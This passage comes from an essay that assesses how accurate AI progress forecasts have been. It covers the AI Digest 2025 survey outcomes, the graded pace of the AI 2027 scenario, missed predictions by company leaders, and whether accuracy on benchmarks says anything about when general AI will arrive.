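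This record suggests that the researchers' 2047 date for HLMI is too late. It doesn't show by how much, because proving theorems is one of AI's strongest skills and HLMI also includes physical work.

**The AI Digest survey.** A group that already expected AGI soon did much better over one year. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey of 421 people, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, that asked what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

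| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software bugs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
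| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model's score of 24% on FrontierMath was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Forecasters who answered after the announcement could use that score as their starting point.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which grew almost fivefold in the year. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but even the more optimistic respondents expected revenue only to triple, which would have given about $19 billion from the corrected figure of about $6.4 billion.

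The AI Futures Project grades its AI 2027 scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that to about 75% as more data came in. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them.

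A pace can be turned into a date. If *P* is when the scenario came out, *S* is when something happens in it and *r* is the pace, the event should happen at

*T* = *P* + (*S* − *P*) / *r*

The scenario was published in April 2025 and reaches full automation of coding around the start of 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, until December 2027, and at 75% it would take 28 months, until August 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this calculation was too simple because they expected companies to add chips and staff more slowly. Adjusting for that at the 65% pace moved the date to mid-2028.

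Results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. SWE-bench scores were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%. Time horizons were at 104% of the pace the group had intended to forecast, but only 66% of the pace in its published graph, which contained an error. These comparisons also come from the group that made the forecast. Still, *AI 2027* was one of the most aggressive forecasts of its time, so even 65% of its pace was faster than most people expected.

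### The leaders' misses

The best-known missed forecast by a company leader is Amodei's. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. He later said this had come true at Anthropic, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines the company merged into its software. The share was closer to 90% only if it included code like single-use scripts.

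A year after Amodei's prediction, Daring Fireball revisited it in *Claim Chowder* (2026), expecting to find it laughable, but concluded that AI probably was generating 90% or more of new lines of code by then. Amodei seems to have been right about the direction, though his date was some months too early.

AI Forecast Ledger had judged five predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Three of the four came from company leaders: Amodei's about code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent claims, so its one-in-five success rate isn't a fair estimate of how often leaders are right.

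These misses fit Todd's rule that what leaders promised in six months took between six and 18. The rule is hard to apply to AGI because it can be read in two ways. If leaders are up to a year late however far ahead they forecast, Hassabis's "two to three years" from October 2026 becomes late 2028 to late 2030. If they are late by a factor of up to three, it becomes late 2028 to late 2035. Both readings give the same range for six-month forecasts, so those forecasts can't show which is right.

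### Whether accuracy on benchmarks carries over

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the survey's respondents were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for human-level AI. This would "naively" suggest that such AI is on track for 2030, but the project is cautious about how much to infer from the survey's good results.

The survey contains the best reason to doubt this. People who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI found that the group expecting it later did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If both groups can predict benchmarks equally well, a good score can't show which of them is right about AGI.

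Individual results support the same conclusion. Cotra came third in the survey, and Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413, or eighth among the 138 who answered before o3. In 2023, their forecasts for when AI could do nearly all remote work were nine years apart.

Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. RE-Bench gives an AI one clear problem at a time and quick feedback, as Epoch AI points out, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario implies task lengths, at 80% reliability, 111 times those OpenAI measured internally and 114 times Google's. By that measure, AI progress is far behind the scenario's schedule, whatever the average across other metrics.

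The size of this difference is disputed. Redwood Research estimated that AI's time horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that the difference wasn't growing quickly. Part of the disagreement may come from using different success rates, since Naam compares tasks that AI completes 80% of the time and Redwood Research uses 50%.

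Revenue partly answers the objection, because customers pay for useful work rather than benchmark scores. Revenue was also what even optimistic forecasters underestimated most. But a company can earn a great deal from AI that helps programmers without being any closer to AI that can run a hospital. The forecasting record is therefore a good reason to have brought forward dates for an Automated Coder. It supports a smaller change for AI that can do every kind of work, because none of the forecasts scored so far tested that ability.
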